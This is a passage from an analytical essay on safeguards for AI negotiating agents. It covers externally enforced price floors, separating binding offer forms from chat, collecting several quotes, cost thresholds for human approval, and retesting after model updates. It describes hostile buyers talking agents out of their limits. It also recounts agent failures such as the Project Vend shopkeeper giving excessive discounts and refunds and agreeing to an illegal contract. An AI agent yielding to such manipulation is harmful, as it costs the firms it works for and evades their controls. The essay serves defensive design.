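A persuasive buyer may talk the agent out of a price limit in its prompt, but a limit enforced by separate software holds whatever the agent writes. If the firm sets a floor of 48 this way, hostile buyers will probably still buy, because they value the item at 60, and each one will cost the firm 4 instead of 9.

The floor also blocks some profitable deals. The firm profits at any price above 40, but it loses every honest customer whose limit is between 40 and 48. Suppose a tenth of the honest customers can pay no more than 46 and would have bought at 44, for a profit of 4 each. The table shows the cost of the floor for 10,000 potential sales.

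| Hostile buyers | Loss without floor | Loss to hostile buyers with floor | Profit lost on honest buyers | Total loss with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 2,000 | 3,800 | 5,800 |
| 60% | 54,000 | 24,000 | 1,600 | 25,600 |

On these figures, the floor is worth having only if more than about 7% of buyers are hostile. A firm could start with a floor just above cost and raise it if low prices become more common. The initial floor would prevent loss-making sales and give up almost nothing.

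If buyers learn that the floor is 48, those who used to pay 52 may start to insist on paying only 48. The firm should therefore keep the floor private, even though a visible limit can be a useful commitment against a buyer who demands 43.

The limit has to cover the whole deal. In *Project Vend*, refunds and store credits rose as discounts fell, so a floor that applied only to the checkout price would have missed much of the problem. The software should subtract the cost of refunds, credits, free delivery and gifts before it compares the price with the floor. It also needs accurate supplier costs, because a floor of 48 allows sales at a loss if the supplier has raised its price to 50.

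### Binding offers apart from conversation

The shopkeeper set prices in the same conversations in which customers pleaded for discounts. In a safer system, nothing said in the chat would commit the agent to a deal until it filled in a separate form with the item, the price, any extras and an expiry date. Bergemann and colleagues used a similar separation in their tournament. The form also provides a definite number to check against the price limit.

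Keeping the chat separate from the form that sets the price makes each sale a little slower and can annoy customers. A customer who was told "45 is fine" in the chat and then sees 48 on the form may feel cheated, and the firm may not be legally able to disown what its agent wrote. The software can reduce this risk by blocking prices in the chat that don't match a form. The separation doesn't help if the agent has come to believe a false claim, because the agent will then put the bad price on the form.

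### Several quotes before a purchase

A rule that the agent must collect several quotes would address the habit, seen in Magentic Marketplace, of accepting the first proposal. Suppose sellers' prices are equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 60. The lowest of n quotes averages 50 + 10/(n + 1):

| Quotes | Average lowest price | Saving from the last quote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | – |
| 2 | 53.3 | 1.7 |
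| 3 | 52.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

If each quote costs 0.6 in time and fees, the agent should get three. It should get many more for a purchase of 5,000 with the same relative spread, and one for something as cheap as a sandwich.

A good early offer may expire while the agent waits. A seller could also abuse the rule by registering under three names and sending three high quotes. The agent should count only sellers that the platform has verified as independent, and the software should compare the full cost, including delivery. A low quote from a seller who lies about the goods will pass this check, so the agent still has to verify important claims.

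### Human approval

In the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic kept the shopkeeper away from the payment system so that it always had to check with a person before buying anything. This level of caution is affordable for one small shop. For a firm with thousands of sales, reviewing a deal is worthwhile when

chance the deal is bad × chance the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review

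Suppose a review costs 20, the reviewer catches 80% of bad deals, and a successful trick costs the firm 15% of the deal's value. If 5% of counterparts are hostile, review saves more than it costs, on average, for deals above about 3,300. If 60% are hostile, the threshold falls to about 280. When a counterpart has made a threat, the firm may be almost certain that the counterpart is hostile, and the threshold is then about 170.

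Counterparts may split a large deal into small ones to stay under the limit, so the limit should apply to each counterpart's total over a week or a month. Size alone is also a poor guide to risk. The onion contract was worth only $260 (400 pounds at $0.65 per pound), but it was illegal. Approval should be required for any unfamiliar type of contract, and for anything that hires people or changes who is in charge.

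The reviewer should see the evidence behind the deal, not just the agent's summary, which may repeat the counterpart's false claims. A second copy of the same model is a weak substitute for a human reviewer, as the shop's chief executive showed.

Requiring approval takes a reviewer's time and loses customers who won't wait. If every threat brings in a manager, people who want a manager's attention will learn to make threats. But requiring approval also lets the agent truthfully say that it has no authority to go lower, which is the advantage Schelling saw in a buyer whose board can't meet for months.

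### Retesting after each update

A new version of a model may have different habits, so the firm should repeat the search for weaknesses before it switches. Suppose an update might raise the gap from $3 to $9. With 500 hostile buyers a year, that would cost the firm an extra $3,000 a year. If a new search costs $300 and would reliably reveal the problem, it is worth running when the chance of that increase is above 10%.

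The firm also loses money while it waits. If the new version would earn 1 more per sale, a two-week delay costs a firm with 10,000 sales a year about 385. The firm can reduce this cost by giving the new version a small share of low-value sales while testing continues. It should also keep the old version available, or have people ready to take over if the supplier withdraws that version.

Changes to instructions and tools need the same treatment. A new tool for issuing refunds, for example, gives a counterpart something new to ask for. Changing one thing at a time makes the results easier to interpret than they were in *Project Vend*, but it takes longer.

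### Which deals to hand over

Zhu, Cui and colleagues found in their PieArena tests that GPT-5 negotiated at least as well as trained business students. They think frontier agents are already capable enough for high-stakes use, though not yet robust. Ríos and colleagues found that opening offers strongly predicted outcomes, and they want such biases reduced before agents negotiate in the real world. PieArena measured how well agents do against ordinary opponents, which is good evidence for only some deals.

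The more confident view fits a deal with a known counterpart that expects to do business again and has few chances to experiment on the agent. A manufacturer could let an agent negotiate next year's packaging contract with a supplier it has used for ten years, then have a manager check the terms before signing. The sum may be large, but the supplier would risk the relationship by cheating, and a bad draft does no harm unless someone signs it. An agent can reasonably close routine purchases of standard goods alone if it has a hard price cap and several quotes.

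The more cautious view fits a sales channel where anonymous buyers can restart a negotiation as often as they like. Each sale may be tiny, but one trick can work thousands of times. Until newly trained opponents stop finding expensive weaknesses, the firm should use fixed prices there or let a simple program calculate the offers.

Caution also makes sense for a deal that a person makes only once and can't easily judge afterwards, such as a legal settlement or a starting salary. An applicant whose agent accepts $57,000 when the employer would have paid $60,000 loses $3,000 a year for as long as the difference lasts. Like the people Haiku represented, the applicant may never notice. The agent can still research salaries and draft replies, but the applicant should decide when to accept.
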